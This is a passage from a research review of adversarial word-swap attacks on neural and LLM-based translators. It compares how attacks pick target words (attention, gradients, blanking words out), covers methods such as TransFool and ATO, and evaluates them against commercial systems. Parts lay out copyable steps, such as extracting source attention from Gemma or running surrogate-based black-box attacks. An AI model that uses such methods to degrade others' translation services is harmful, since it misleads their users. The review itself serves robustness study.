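2. Try every candidate at every position and keep the swap with the largest effect E. Repeat until 20% of the words have changed.
3. Give each word a saliency score, which is 1 minus the probability that a masked language model assigns to the word from its context. A word that the model expects with a probability of .15 scores .85.
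4. Undo swaps one at a time and look for better ones, in some rounds only at the five positions with the highest saliency. Stop when a full round brings no improvement.

The table compares WSLS with simpler attacks by the average percentage decrease in round-trip BLEU. The first two victim models translate Chinese into English, and the other two are the winning systems from a 2019 translation competition.

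| Attack | RNN | Transformer | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions, random replacements | 43% | 49% | 43% | 43% |
| Random positions, best replacements | 69% | 71% | 64% | 67% |
| Best positions and replacements (steps 1 and 2) | 93% | 94% | 91% | 91% |
| WSLS | 94% | 96% | 92% | 92% |

Choosing good positions added 23 to 27 percentage points, about as much as choosing good replacements, and the local search added little. However, the last three attacks chose their swaps using the same measure and backward model as the table's results, so part of their success may come from finding sentences that this measure handles badly.

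A test on Baidu and Bing is more informative, because the search hadn't used their translations. Sentences changed by WSLS lowered Baidu's round-trip score from 41.8 to between 17 and 19, and Bing's from 38.2 to about 15. Choosing positions at random but still using the best replacements lowered the scores nearly as much, to about 20 for Baidu and 17 to 18 for Bing. The benefit of choosing positions carefully therefore carried over poorly to other systems.

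### Errors in the backward model

A bad round trip doesn't show which of the two models failed. *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which "light" replaces "huge" in a Chinese sentence about a warship. The victim correctly produces "Aegis is a light warship", but the backward model translates "light" into the Chinese for "huge", so the round-trip test wrongly counts the error as the victim's.

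Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent such cases by training their English-to-Chinese backward model further on the test data. The model reached 82.9 BLEU on the original sentences. But the test data did not include translations of the changed sentences, and Lai and colleagues report that the problem remains.

Their solution is to add a second round trip, in which the backward model translates the victim's translation y′ into the source language and the victim translates the result forward again. If the final translation is close to y′, the backward model probably translated y′ correctly, so the damage in the first round trip must come from the victim. An attack counts only if the first round trip loses more than a threshold β and the second loses less than a threshold γ, both relative to the same trips for the original sentence pair.

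The second test removed 23% of the supposed attacks for Chinese to English, 12.5% for English to German and about 11% for English to French. Some of these were real attacks. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the test can discard a real attack if the victim model makes a new mistake in the last translation step of the second trip.

They also update the reference when they change the source. If "oppose" replaces "support" in the Chinese sentence, a masked language model trained on sentence pairs makes the matching change in the English reference. This addresses the original problem directly, but the quality of the new reference depends on the model that edits it.

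A round trip can also record a loss when neither model has made an error. In the river sentence, suppose "shore" replaces "bank", and the victim correctly translates both versions with "Ufer". The backward model must translate "Ufer" with one English word. If it outputs "bank", the original comes back perfectly, but the changed sentence comes back with the wrong noun and a BLEU score of about .60. The test records a loss of 40% because German doesn't preserve the distinction. The second round trip wouldn't help, since "Ufer" becomes "bank" and then "Ufer" again. Only a high enough β excludes this case. Lai and colleagues set β to .5 for English to German, which would exclude it, but to .01 for Chinese to English.

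The opposite can happen when "bank" replaces "shore". If the victim model wrongly produces "auf der Bank" and the backward model translates this as "on the bank", the back-translation matches the English input exactly, even though a German reader would think the people sat on a bench.

### What similarity scores miss

Replacing "bank" with "shore" in "They sat on the bank and watched the river" gives a source BLEU of .60. Replacing it with "bridge" also gives .60, because BLEU checks only whether words match. With chrF, "shore" scores .79 and "bridge" scores .81, because "bridge" begins with the same letter as "bank". An antonym, or a synonym for the wrong sense, can also get a high score. The scores also depend on sentence length. One swap in the middle of a 20-word sentence gives a BLEU score of .86, whatever the new word means.

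Michel and colleagues measured how well such scores agree with people. They collected human ratings for 900 pairs of French source sentences and 1,200 pairs of English translations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the correlations were:

| Score | French sources | English translations |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | .415 | .357 |
| METEOR | .440 | .478 |
| chrF | .586 | .497 |

Even chrF, the best of the three metrics, explains only about a third of the variation in the French ratings (.586² ≈ .34) and a quarter in the English ones.

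One of the paper's examples shows how a score can miss an obvious error. Misspelling two words in the French for "It was in July 1969" changed the translation from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". The month has disappeared, but the relative loss is 0, apparently because the switch from "was" to "is" brought the translation closer to the reference, "This is from July, 1969", and made up for the missing month. The source similarity is only .54, although any French reader could understand the misspelled sentence. The criterion therefore classes the attack as a failure.

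### What a human judge should check

Michel and colleagues have people rate how similar two sentences are in meaning on a scale from 0 to 5. A 0 means that the meanings are completely different or that one sentence is meaningless, and a 2 means that some key information differs. A 4 means that the meaning is essentially the same but some wording is unnatural, and a 5 means that the meaning is the same and both sentences are well formed. Two people rate each pair separately, and if they disagree, a third decides.

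This works well for the source side, where a word swap should score at least 4. It works less well for the translations, because the raters compared two English sentences, one of them the old reference. They couldn't tell whether a difference was an error or a correct translation of the new source.

A better check needs bilingual judges who see each source sentence next to its own translation, without knowing which version is the original. They can apply the three conditions from the "bank" and "shore" examples without relying on the old reference. They should also mark which words in the translation are wrong and say whether these would mislead a reader.

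To catch antonyms and wrong senses, the judges need enough of the surrounding text to know which sense the author intended. They should also see a random sample of the attacks that the automatic score rejected, or they will never see errors like the missing month.

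## Does attention pick better targets than other methods?

A fair comparison of methods for choosing which words to replace keeps the rest of the attack the same. If two attacks also choose replacements differently, the better one may succeed because of its replacements rather than its targets. Few published comparisons meet this standard. In those that do, attention usually beat random choice on translation models, but on classifiers it lost to a method that blanks out each word in turn and measures how much the output changes. The experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and tested systems of that time.

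### Changing only the positions

Zeng and Xiong tested three versions of one attack that differed only in how they drew source positions: uniformly at random, in proportion to the size of the gradient, or in proportion to the first target token's attention. They attacked a base Transformer that they had trained on three million English-Chinese sentence pairs from United Nations documents. The table gives the model's scores on 2,000 test sentences, where a lower score means more damage. BERTScore compares word vectors instead of exact words.

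| Positions chosen by | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 17.4 | 83.4 |
| Random draw | 19.2 | 83.8 |
| Gradient | 22.2 | 84.7 |

Replacing words chosen by attention lowered BLEU by 1.8 points more than replacing words chosen at random. The three rules for choosing words ranked in the same order on three retrained versions of the model, where attention's advantage over random choice ranged from 0.7 to 2.8 points. The paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between runs, although all three rules involve a random draw.

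The poor result for gradients surprised Zeng and Xiong. They scored each word by the largest absolute entry in the gradient with respect to its embedding, and they suggest this number may not measure a word's importance. The score also ignores the gradient's direction. A large gradient means some small change to the embedding would hurt the translation, but there may be no real word in that direction. The result is therefore evidence against one crude use of gradients, but we can infer little from it about attacks that use them to choose the position and the new word together.

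### Attention or the front of the sentence?

The first target token usually attends most to the start of the source, so this attack mostly replaces words near the front, while random choice replaces words throughout the sentence. The 1.8-point difference could therefore be due to word position alone.

Zeng and Xiong's position experiments make this a serious possibility. At each of ten anchor points x̂, they sampled positions x with probability proportional to exp(−(x − x̂)²). Away from the ends of the sentence, the anchor gets 56% of the probability and each neighbouring word gets 21%. They did not use attention weights to choose positions, yet the damage shrank as the anchor moved from front to back.

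They didn't test an attack that only favors words near the start of the sentence. An attacker could build one by averaging the first target token's attention at each position over many sentences, then sampling every position to attack from that fixed distribution. If this did as much damage, the attention weights of the individual sentence would add nothing, and the attacker wouldn't need access to the victim model. Sentences whose translation begins with a word from late in the source would be the most informative test, because the two methods would choose different positions in them.

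Another of their experiments supports the idea that early errors spread. When they altered words in the target prefix, the English-Chinese model predicted 61.3% of the target words correctly, down from 71.2% with no changes. Altering source words lowered the figure further, to 55.8%. They measured this with the prefix supplied to the model, as in training, because no attacker can edit it directly. The result is a reason to attack the source words that correspond to the start of the translation, however the attacker finds them.

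### Google, Baidu and a Helsinki model

The experiments with the Hybrid Attentive Attack covered more systems. They compared it with five other attacks on English-to-Chinese translation, using two sets of Wikipedia sentences and one set of news sentences. Each attack replaced one to five words per sentence.

| Attack | How it finds positions | How it finds replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Attentive Attack | attention | RoBERTa, then sentence similarity |
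| Random baseline | random draw | RoBERTa, then sentence similarity |
| Morpheus-Attack | search for the largest fall in BLEU | synonyms |
| BERT-ATTACK | BERT's scores for original and predicted words | BERT |
| Seq2Sick | optimization against the victim's scores | same optimization |
| PSO | search guided by BLEU | HowNet, a database of word meanings |

The paper reports that the hybrid attack did the most damage on every test set and for every number of swaps. But only the random baseline chooses replacement words the same way, so only that comparison isolates the effect of attention. The hybrid attack may have beaten Morpheus-Attack, for instance, because RoBERTa's words do more damage than synonyms.

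Even the comparison with the random baseline is slightly uneven, because the researchers tuned λ, the balance between the two kinds of attention, for each victim model, while the random baseline had nothing to tune. The versions that use only cross-attention or only self-attention have no λ, so they allow a fairer comparison. They beat the attacks without attention in most cases.

Attention may also help by avoiding words that hardly matter. Random selection picks "the" as readily as a noun, and changing "the" to "a" often makes no difference to a Chinese translation because Chinese has no articles. The attention-based attacks mostly replaced nouns, along with a larger share of verbs than the other attacks. An attacker could get some of the same benefit by choosing randomly among nouns and verbs, which requires only a part-of-speech tagger. The experiments didn't include that baseline.

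Replacing such words also tends to lower BLEU more, because BLEU compares the output with the reference for the original sentence, and replacing a verb usually changes the correct translation more than replacing an article does. Some of attention's advantage may therefore come from the victim model correctly translating a more important new word. The same problem affects Zeng and Xiong's BLEU scores.

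To test whether the attacks transfer, the researchers created one-word attacks for mBART, a multilingual model from Facebook, and gave the sentences to Google, Baidu and the Helsinki model. The attention-based attacks again did the most damage. But this hardly tested transfer for the two versions without λ, because they take both positions and replacements from models other than the victim and so should produce the same sentences for mBART as for Google. The attacks that search against a victim's output were tuned to mBART and could lose that advantage on another system. The result shows a practical benefit of not depending on the victim, but the random baseline has the same benefit.

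### Blanking out words one by one

Hsieh and colleagues' attacks on classifiers provide the clearest comparison between attention and a strong alternative. Their three main rules each select one word to replace: the word with the highest attention, the word with the lowest attention, or the word whose removal changes the output probabilities most. The attack then tries random words from the vocabulary at that position until the classifier gives a wrong answer. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with each rule on 100 texts.

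| Locating rule | Reviews, LSTM | Reviews, BERT | Entailment, LSTM | Entailment, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attention | 62% | 17% | 78% | 54% |
| Lowest attention | 16% | 11% | 57% | 53% |
| Blanking out each word | 79% | 52% | 95% | 75% |

("Entailment" is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.)

Attention was good at identifying the words where the LSTM was vulnerable on reviews, but it was little help against BERT. On entailment, attacks on BERT succeeded about as often when they targeted the words with the lowest attention as when they targeted those with the highest. The study's random baseline succeeded on only about 1% of reviews, but it makes only one replacement. Targeting the lowest-attention words is a better comparison because it allows as many attempts as targeting the highest-attention words.

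Blanking out words had the highest success rate in every column, and on BERT's reviews it succeeded three times as often as attention. This makes sense, since it measures an actual change in the output. But it takes 21 runs of the model for a 20-word sentence, while one run yields all the attention weights. An attacker with white-box access can usually manage the extra runs. Avoiding them matters more in a black-box attack, where each run is a query to someone else's service and attention from a surrogate needs no queries.

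### Are Transformers harder to attack?

Hsieh and colleagues concluded that self-attention makes models more robust. They extended the claim to translation with two experiments on English and German, neither of which used attention to choose the words to attack.

In the first, the attack could change up to three words and had to make a chosen keyword appear in the translation. It succeeded for 27.5% of sentences on an LSTM and 10.5% on a Transformer. In one success on the Transformer, the keyword was "Art" ("kind" or "manner"). Changing "in this vein" to "as this vein" turned the German "in diesem Sinne" into "als diese Art" and also changed the verb at the other end of the sentence.

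In the second experiment, the researchers put a common typo into one random word per sentence. The LSTM's BLEU score fell from 25.1 to 13.4, a loss of 46%, and the Transformer's fell from 34.9 to 26.0, a loss of 25%. But the researchers trained the LSTM themselves on about 453,000 sentence pairs and downloaded a pretrained Transformer, so the models differed in more than their design. Michel and colleagues, by contrast, found that neighbour swaps hurt their Transformers more than their LSTMs.

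Hsieh and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Take one self-attention layer with one head, and suppose that swapping word k changes its vector by Δ. For any other word i, only one attention score changes, the one between i and k. It changes by

xᵢ · z, with z = W_Q W_Kᵀ Δ

Here xᵢ is the vector for word i, and W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce the queries and keys. The vector z is the same for every i, so the score changes a lot only for words whose vectors point in a similar direction to z, or in the opposite one. If the word vectors are spread evenly over a unit sphere in d dimensions, few of them do:

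average size of the change ≤ Cδ / √d

chance of a change of at least ε ≤ Cδ / (ε√d)

δ is the greatest possible length of Δ, and C is the product of the norms (sizes) of the two matrices. With 512 dimensions and C and δ both equal to 1, the average change is at most .044, and the chance of a change of .5 or more is at most 9%. In a recurrent network, by contrast, each word's vector feeds into the next, so a swap alters every later vector. Hsieh and colleagues checked this on the review classifiers. A one-word swap changed the LSTM's vectors by 83% of their length on average, and BERT's by 56%.

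The bound gives little help in choosing which word to replace, because it doesn't include the attention weight of word k and so is the same for every position. It covers the scores but not the value vectors, and a new value vector can change the output even when the weights barely change. Also, real word vectors aren't spread evenly over a sphere, and the effect of a swap spreads further with each layer.

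### An attack without a locating rule

TransFool doesn't rank words at all. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, let the gradient act on every token at once:

1. Start from the embeddings of the original tokens.
2. Move all of them a small step in the direction that lowers L = L_adv + αL_sim + βL_LM. The first term is the average log-probability of the reference translation, so lowering it makes the correct translation less likely. The second is the average cosine distance between old and new tokens. The third is a language model's average surprise at the new sentence.
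3. Replace each moved embedding with the most similar real token. Most positions return to their original token, and a few end up with a different one.
4. Translate the result. Stop if its BLEU score has fallen to 40% of the original translation's score or less, and otherwise repeat, up to 500 times.

The similarity term has a large weight (α = 20), which keeps most of the sentence unchanged. A token changes only where replacing it with a similar one does enough damage to outweigh the similarity penalty. An attention-based attack chooses its positions before checking whether good replacements exist there.

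The table shows white-box results on Marian, a family of Transformer models that each handle one language pair. An attack succeeds if the translation loses more than half of its BLEU score.

| Languages | TransFool | Neighbour swaps | Seq2Sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 69% | 37% | 27% |
| English to German | 69% | 39% | 36% |
| English to Chinese | 74% | 31% | 29% |

TransFool also changed about 12% to 14% of tokens, fewer than either of the other two methods. Its stopping rule uses nearly the same BLEU ratio that defines success, which gives it some advantage.

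TransFool also worked without the victim model's gradients. Sadrizadeh and colleagues used Marian's gradients to attack mBART50, a multilingual translator, and queried mBART50 only to decide when to stop. TransFool succeeded for 63% to 70% of sentences with an average of 23 to 36 queries each, while WSLS, the word-saliency attack of Zhang and colleagues, succeeded for 40% to 56% and needed more than 1,200 queries. The attacks also transferred across target languages. Those developed on an English-to-German model succeeded for about 61% of sentences on English-to-French systems.

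Many of these successes may not preserve meaning. In one example, TransFool replaced "Oregon" with "Quebec" in a sentence about a place enlisting 5,000 drivers for an experiment. In the French translation, Quebec "has" 5,000 drivers, and the description of it as the most eager participant is missing. Those are real translation errors, but the swap also changed which place the original sentence was about, so an author who has to keep the original message couldn't use it.

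None of these experiments included an attention-based attack. TransFool and the Hybrid Attentive Attack both beat Seq2Sick, but on different sentences and by different measures, so the two can't be ranked. TransFool shows that an attacker with a surrogate model's gradients can succeed without using its attention weights.

### Does attention measure importance?

These results are part of a wider dispute, which began with text classifiers, about whether a high attention weight means that a word matters. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by how much the output changes when a word is left out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. The ranges in the table cover the different answers a classifier could give.

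| Task (recurrent model) | Attention and gradient | Attention and leaving words out |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | .37 | .30–.31 |
| World or business news | .35–.42 | .32–.35 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | .08–.13 | .05–.14 |
| Entailment | .36–.42 | .43–.44 |

A τ of .37 means the two rankings agree on the order of about 69% of word pairs, where chance would give 50%. In a simpler model that doesn't mix information between words before applying attention, τ with gradients on film reviews rose to about .65. Jain and Wallace suspect that mixing causes the weak agreement, because each attention weight applies to a vector that may already contain information from the whole text. Translation encoders also mix information heavily, so the same problem could well affect them, but Jain and Wallace left translation to later work.

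An attacker only needs the top few words in the ranking to be right. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that attention might agree well with the other measures on those words, because the order of the many unimportant words adds noise to τ.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, come closer to testing the top of the ranking. They removed the item with the highest attention weight from a classifier's attention layer, rescaled the remaining weights, and compared the effect with removing a random item. The top item nearly always had the larger effect. On one of four datasets, removing only the top item changed the decision in 8.7% of texts, and removing only the random one did so in 1.3%. In about 90% of texts, neither changed it. (The items in this test were whole sentences.)

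They then removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. Ranking by attention often took fewer removals than a random order but clearly more than ranking by gradients. In 10 of 16 models, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the texts. These gradients were taken with respect to the attention weights, so the result doesn't contradict Zeng and Xiong's finding about the gradients of embeddings.

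Jain and Wallace's other argument is that changing a trained model's attention weights often barely changes its prediction. They tested this by shuffling the weights and by searching for very different weights that gave almost the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that the parts of a model that compute its attention weights were trained together with the rest, so weights inserted from outside don't represent anything the model would do. They also argue that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one wrong. On some of the tasks, attention wasn't necessary. A news classifier with equal weights on all words scored .960, compared with .964 for one with learned weights.

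In one test, a simple model that sees each word without its context used the attention weights from a trained LSTM. When detecting diabetes from hospital notes, it scored .753 with those weights, .699 with weights it learned itself and .404 with equal weights. The LSTM's weights evidently contain some information about which words matter.

For an attacker, the weak agreement between attention and other measures of importance matters more than the disputed claim that shuffled attention weights would give the same output, because someone who swaps words can't shuffle the weights at will. Wiegreffe and Pinter call the experiments on agreement "convincing".

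*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends replacing attention with saliency methods, which are designed to score the importance of input words and include gradient-based methods. An attacker with white-box access could do the same, although Zeng and Xiong's result shows that a poorly chosen gradient score can pick worse targets than random selection.

### What carries over to translation

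Attention may be a better guide to important words in translation, which involves two sequences, than in classification. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes a study in which attention agreed with other importance measures and with human judgments on tasks with two sequences, but not on tasks with only one. The review doesn't settle the matter, and according to a later survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), the debate is unlikely to end soon.

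Studies of translation models suggest that how well attention identifies important source words depends on which word of the translation is being generated. Moradi and colleagues found that changing attention affected content words much more than function words, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that many prepositions attend mostly to the end marker or the final full stop. An attacker who sums attention over the whole translation weights both kinds of word equally. Leaving out the attention rows for function words would probably give a better ranking of source words, but none of the attacks described here does this.

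Encoder self-attention looks like a weaker guide to which words to attack. In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) trained Transformers in which seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer followed fixed patterns, such as attending to the previous or next word, and only the eighth was learned.

| Encoder heads | English to German | German to English | Vietnamese to English |
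|---|---|---|---|
| All eight learned | 25.02 | 30.99 | 26.15 |
| Seven fixed, one learned | 24.63 | 30.61 | 29.16 |
| All eight fixed | 24.64 | 30.56 | 28.97 |

Replacing learned attention heads with fixed ones lowered scores by less than half a BLEU point between English and German, and it improved translation for Vietnamese, which had far less training data. The fixed heads give the same weights to all sentences of the same length. For example, a head that attends to the previous word gives every word except the last a column sum of 1. Ranking words by these sums could reflect only their positions, even though the model translates about as well as one with learned heads.

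This result weakens but doesn't refute the case for the self-attention half of the Hybrid Attentive Attack. Learned weights may still show which words matter even if a model doesn't need those weights, and the attack takes its weights from BERT, not from a translation model. Raganato and colleagues left cross-attention unchanged, so their result doesn't affect rules that use only cross-attention.

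The learned head did help with ambiguous words. On one German-to-English test of word senses, accuracy was 83.4% with that head and 81.6% with it switched off. An attacker looking for the context word that determines the meaning of "bank" might therefore do better to find the few heads that carry this information than to average all eight, which would mix them with heads that mostly track position.

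### Attention on commas and full stops

High attention weights sometimes fall on tokens that carry little meaning. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020) reports that models may attend to commas, full stops and the marker that separates two pieces of text. One cause it identifies is the "combinatorial shortcut", in which the pattern of weights itself passes information to later layers. For instance, a hypothetical review classifier could attend to the comma when a review is positive and to the full stop when it is negative. Later layers could then classify the review by which mark received the weight, and the word that made the review positive might receive almost none.

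Dropping punctuation and markers from the ranking removes the useless targets, but it doesn't recover the words that led the model to attend to those tokens. Blanking out each word could still find those words, because it measures a word's effect on the output regardless of how the information gets there.

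## Do current translation systems still fail under word swaps?

Current systems still make mistakes when someone swaps words in the source text, but the recent tests use swaps that change the text's meaning. No one appears to have published an attention-based attack on a translator built on a large language model. The attacks described so far mostly targeted small encoder-decoder models, but Fuxa and Macháček point out in *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) that language models have become central to high-quality text translation.

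### Finding the source in a language model's attention

Most large language models are decoder-only, so they have no separate encoder and no cross-attention. As Peters and Martins (2024) explain in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, the source sentence is part of the text that the decoder reads. The instructions, the source and the translation form one sequence, and each token attends to itself and to everything before it. The grid that the locating rules need is a small block inside a much larger self-attention grid.

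Fuxa and Macháček recovered this block for a harmless purpose. Their system translates speech while the speaker is still talking, and it uses attention to detect when a draft translation relies on words that the speaker hasn't finished. They worked with Gemma-4 E4B, a language model from Google. An attacker could copy their steps:

1. Write the prompt in a fixed layout, to keep track of which positions hold the source tokens.
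2. Choose the heads. Fuxa and Macháček had another language model match words between example sentences and their translations. For each language pair, they kept the eight heads whose largest weight most often fell on the matching source word.
3. Save the queries and keys of these heads while the model runs. This is necessary because fast inference software computes attention internally and never outputs the weights.
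4. Recompute the weights from the target tokens to the source tokens, and average them over the eight heads.

Even then, across 78 test prompts, the tokens of the draft translation put an average of 17% of their attention on the source and 81% on other parts of the prompt, such as the instructions and the translation so far.

The source weights in a row therefore no longer add up to 1, and the attacker has to decide whether to rescale them. Suppose the row for "Ufer" has .30 of its weight on the source, including .24 on "bank", while the row for "das" has only .05 on the source, including .04 on "the". Rescaling raises both "bank" and "the" to .80, whereas the unscaled weights stay at .24 and .04. The unscaled weights are probably the better guide, because they give less influence to target tokens that put little weight on the source.

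Self-attention among the source words has a different problem, a bias toward early words. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so early words collect weight from more rows of the attention matrix. If a model read only a four-word sentence and spread its attention evenly, the first word's column sum would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08 and the last word's would be 0.25. An attacker who ranked words by these sums would mostly be ranking them by position. The Hybrid Attentive Attack avoids this because it uses BERT, which attends in both directions.

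### Which heads matter?

An attacker could also choose heads by their effect on the output. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, using Llama 2 7B and short prompts that asked for the translation of one word. They replaced a single head's output with its output from a prompt that didn't ask for a translation, then measured how much the score of the correct translation changed. Fewer than 5% of heads mattered. Some of these attended mainly to the source word, some to cues such as the name of the target language, and some to neighbouring tokens. Switching off the important heads sharply reduced accuracy, while switching off random ones changed it by no more than about 2%.

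Averaging over all heads would therefore hide the useful ones. But both prompts in the test contained the same source word, so the method could miss a head that passes on the word's identity whether or not the prompt asks for a translation. Single-word prompts also can't show how a model uses the context of a word like "bank". *Translation Heads* (2026) separates heads that identify the target language from heads that carry the translation, and found a partial overlap with the earlier set.

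To attack a commercial service, an attacker would have to do all this on a surrogate model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama on translations hardly changed which heads mattered, but further pre-training changed them considerably. Heads found in an open model may therefore remain useful for attacking translation models fine-tuned from it. If a commercial model was pre-trained differently, the attacker would have to hope that it relies on the same source words as the surrogate.

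### Gradient-guided swaps on current systems

The most thorough recent test of word swaps is by Kalikman and colleagues (August 2026), who use gradients instead of attention to choose which words to swap. The gradients come from Sentinel, a model that predicts translation quality from the source text alone. Their method, Adversarial Translation Optimization (ATO), therefore needs no access to the translation system.

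The simpler version, ATO-Direct, replaces one to three whole words:

1. For each candidate text, compute the gradient of L = D + 20·F + 50·C for every possible swap. D is Sentinel's predicted quality, F is a penalty from a classifier trained to recognize acceptable English, and C is a penalty for drifting away from the other candidates.
2. Shortlist the 200 swaps with the largest gradients, leaving out punctuation and any position changed in the last two rounds.
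3. Create 64 new texts from each candidate, with a higher chance of changing positions that have large gradients.
4. Keep the texts with the lowest L, add a few random ones for variety, and repeat.
5. From all the texts produced along the way, select the one with the lowest perplexity.

ATO-TwoPhase can change every token. Its first phase also allows word fragments and usually produces nonsense. The second phase then swaps tokens only to lower the perplexity. The example sentence started out about the Iraq Study Group and ended up about an insulted Marta. In between, it read "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today".

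The researchers applied both versions to 200 English texts, typically 10 to 20 words long. They translated the results into German, Spanish, Russian, Czech and Icelandic with three systems: NLLB-200, an encoder-decoder model for about 200 languages; TranslateGemma, an open language model for translation; and Gemini-3-Flash, a commercial language model. They scored the translations with xCOMET, which compares each translation with its own source rather than with an outdated reference. People also rated 25 of the texts and their NLLB translations on a scale from 1 to 5.

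| Text | Perplexity | xCOMET | Grammar | Plausibility | Translation quality (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3 | .93 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Paraphrase | 62.4 | .88 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Two words changed by a language model | 119.4 | .86 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| ATO-Direct | 224.9 | .86 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| ATO-TwoPhase | 68.5 | .82 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

ATO-TwoPhase also lowered the xCOMET scores of the two language models, by .11 for Gemini and .09 for TranslateGemma, compared with .13 for NLLB. The losses were smallest for German (.07) and largest for Czech, Russian and Icelandic (.12 to .14). The gap between NLLB and the language models was wider for whole-word swaps (ATO-Direct). Averaged over the five languages, the published scores imply a loss of about .10 for NLLB and .05 to .06 for the language models.

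The two-phase texts have slightly lower perplexity than the originals, but raters judged their grammar to be much worse. Perplexity is an imperfect measure of grammar, and the method searched specifically for texts with low perplexity. The raters agreed poorly on exact grammar scores (.18, where 1 is perfect agreement), but agreement rose to .41 after the researchers corrected for some raters being stricter than others.

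Human raters also found less damage to the translations than xCOMET measured. The drop in their ratings from 3.8 to 3.4 is small for 25 texts, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

### A simpler way to get the same score

For the third row of the table, the researchers asked Qwen 2.5, a language model, to make the text harder to translate into German by replacing exactly two words with ambiguous, idiomatic or culturally specific ones. Replacing "shore" with "bank" would fit that instruction. The resulting texts had the same average xCOMET score as those from ATO-Direct, .86, but people found them much more natural than the ATO-Direct texts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, gave similar results with the same prompt.

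The gradient-guided swaps did far more damage than Qwen's by a second learned metric, MetricX, which runs from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for the worst. Kalikman and colleagues found that Gemini's error score, averaged over the five languages, was 1.9 on the original texts, 2.3 after Qwen's swaps and 3.4 after the gradient-guided ATO-Direct. This result conflicts with the evidence above, which suggests that an attacker would gain little from the gradients.

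The human ratings also favour ATO on this point. NLLB's translations of Qwen's texts and of the two-phase texts both had an average xCOMET score of about .77. But people rated the translations of Qwen's texts 3.9, slightly higher than those of the originals, and the translations of the two-phase texts 3.4. The ratings cover only 25 of the texts, but they suggest that readers don't always find a translation with a lower xCOMET score worse.

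In a test reported in an appendix, the researchers replaced two words per text with common words drawn at random. Across the same three systems and five languages, the average xCOMET score fell to about .75, lower than for either version of ATO. On MetricX, Gemini did about equally badly on these texts and the two-phase ones, scoring around 4.4.

The result doesn't make random choice the better method, since two random words usually turn a sentence into nonsense. Nobody rated the grammar of the random texts, so we can't compare how much each method lowers the score on equally natural text. The result does show that it is easy to lower the score sharply when the source no longer has to make sense.

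### Harder texts are not successful attacks

ATO doesn't optimize for preserving the original text's meaning, since none of the three terms in its objective compares the new text with the original. The drift penalty, C, only keeps the current candidates similar to each other, so they can all move away from the original together. The results therefore measure how well systems translate unusual new texts, not how well they withstand attacks that preserve meaning.

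Some of the new texts have no obvious correct translation. For example, ATO-Direct produced "it was my cable to assist you today", and NLLB translated "cable" into Czech as "telegram", which is hard to fault. The error is clearer with "a sorry investment", which can simply mean a bad investment. NLLB translated it into Spanish as an investment that initially seemed like a failure, adding a detail that isn't in the source.

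In other cases, NLLB replaced or dropped what didn't fit. In one two-phase text, some methods "will not mince to people" with diabetes, which NLLB translated into German as not being helpful. In another text, NLLB left out a whole sentence that it had translated correctly before the edits. Kalikman and colleagues suggest that the edits made the encoder's vectors so unusual that the decoder's attention skipped the sentence. This is the closest the work comes to studying attention, but it is only a hypothesis because they didn't measure the attention weights. All of these examples come from NLLB, so they don't show whether Gemini makes the same kinds of mistakes.

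### Replacement words from inside a language model

The attack in *Adversarial Lens* (Dhole, 2025) replaces tokens in a language model's input with tokens predicted by the model's intermediate layers. A small trained component, called a tuned lens, converts each layer's output into probabilities over the vocabulary, as if the model had to make its prediction at that point. A second version of the attack also has the model rewrite everything after the new token. Dhole calls the attack "attention-based", but it doesn't use attention weights to find important words.

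The attack targeted Llama-3.1-8B, which also supplied the replacements. The model was judging which of two arguments was better, not translating. On 75 test items, accuracy fell from .42 to .34 (about six items) when the prompt included a few examples, and from .60 to .57 (about two items) after fine-tuning.

Some of the variation may well be noise. Dhole tried single-token swaps with 36 combinations of layer and position, and in roughly a quarter of them the model was more accurate on the swapped texts than on the originals. Dhole suggests that swaps late in the text may sometimes clarify it.

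Many swaps also damaged the grammar. One likely reason is that Llama's layers propose a token based only on the words before it. After "They sat on the", Llama might propose "grass" or "floor", but it can't use the words that follow, such as "and watched the river", as BERT and RoBERTa can. Dhole's method could serve as the replacement rule in an attack on translation, but the attacker would still need a rule for locating the words to replace.

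Word swaps have also affected language models on other tasks. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested a model that grades students' answers, and synonym swaps reduced its reliability more than typos or added words did. Some of those swaps changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so the lower grade may have been fair. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) used BERT to replace words in a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave more stable answers in English than in other languages. If the same holds for translation, tests with English sources may underestimate how fragile these models are with other languages.

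### The claim that translation models are robust

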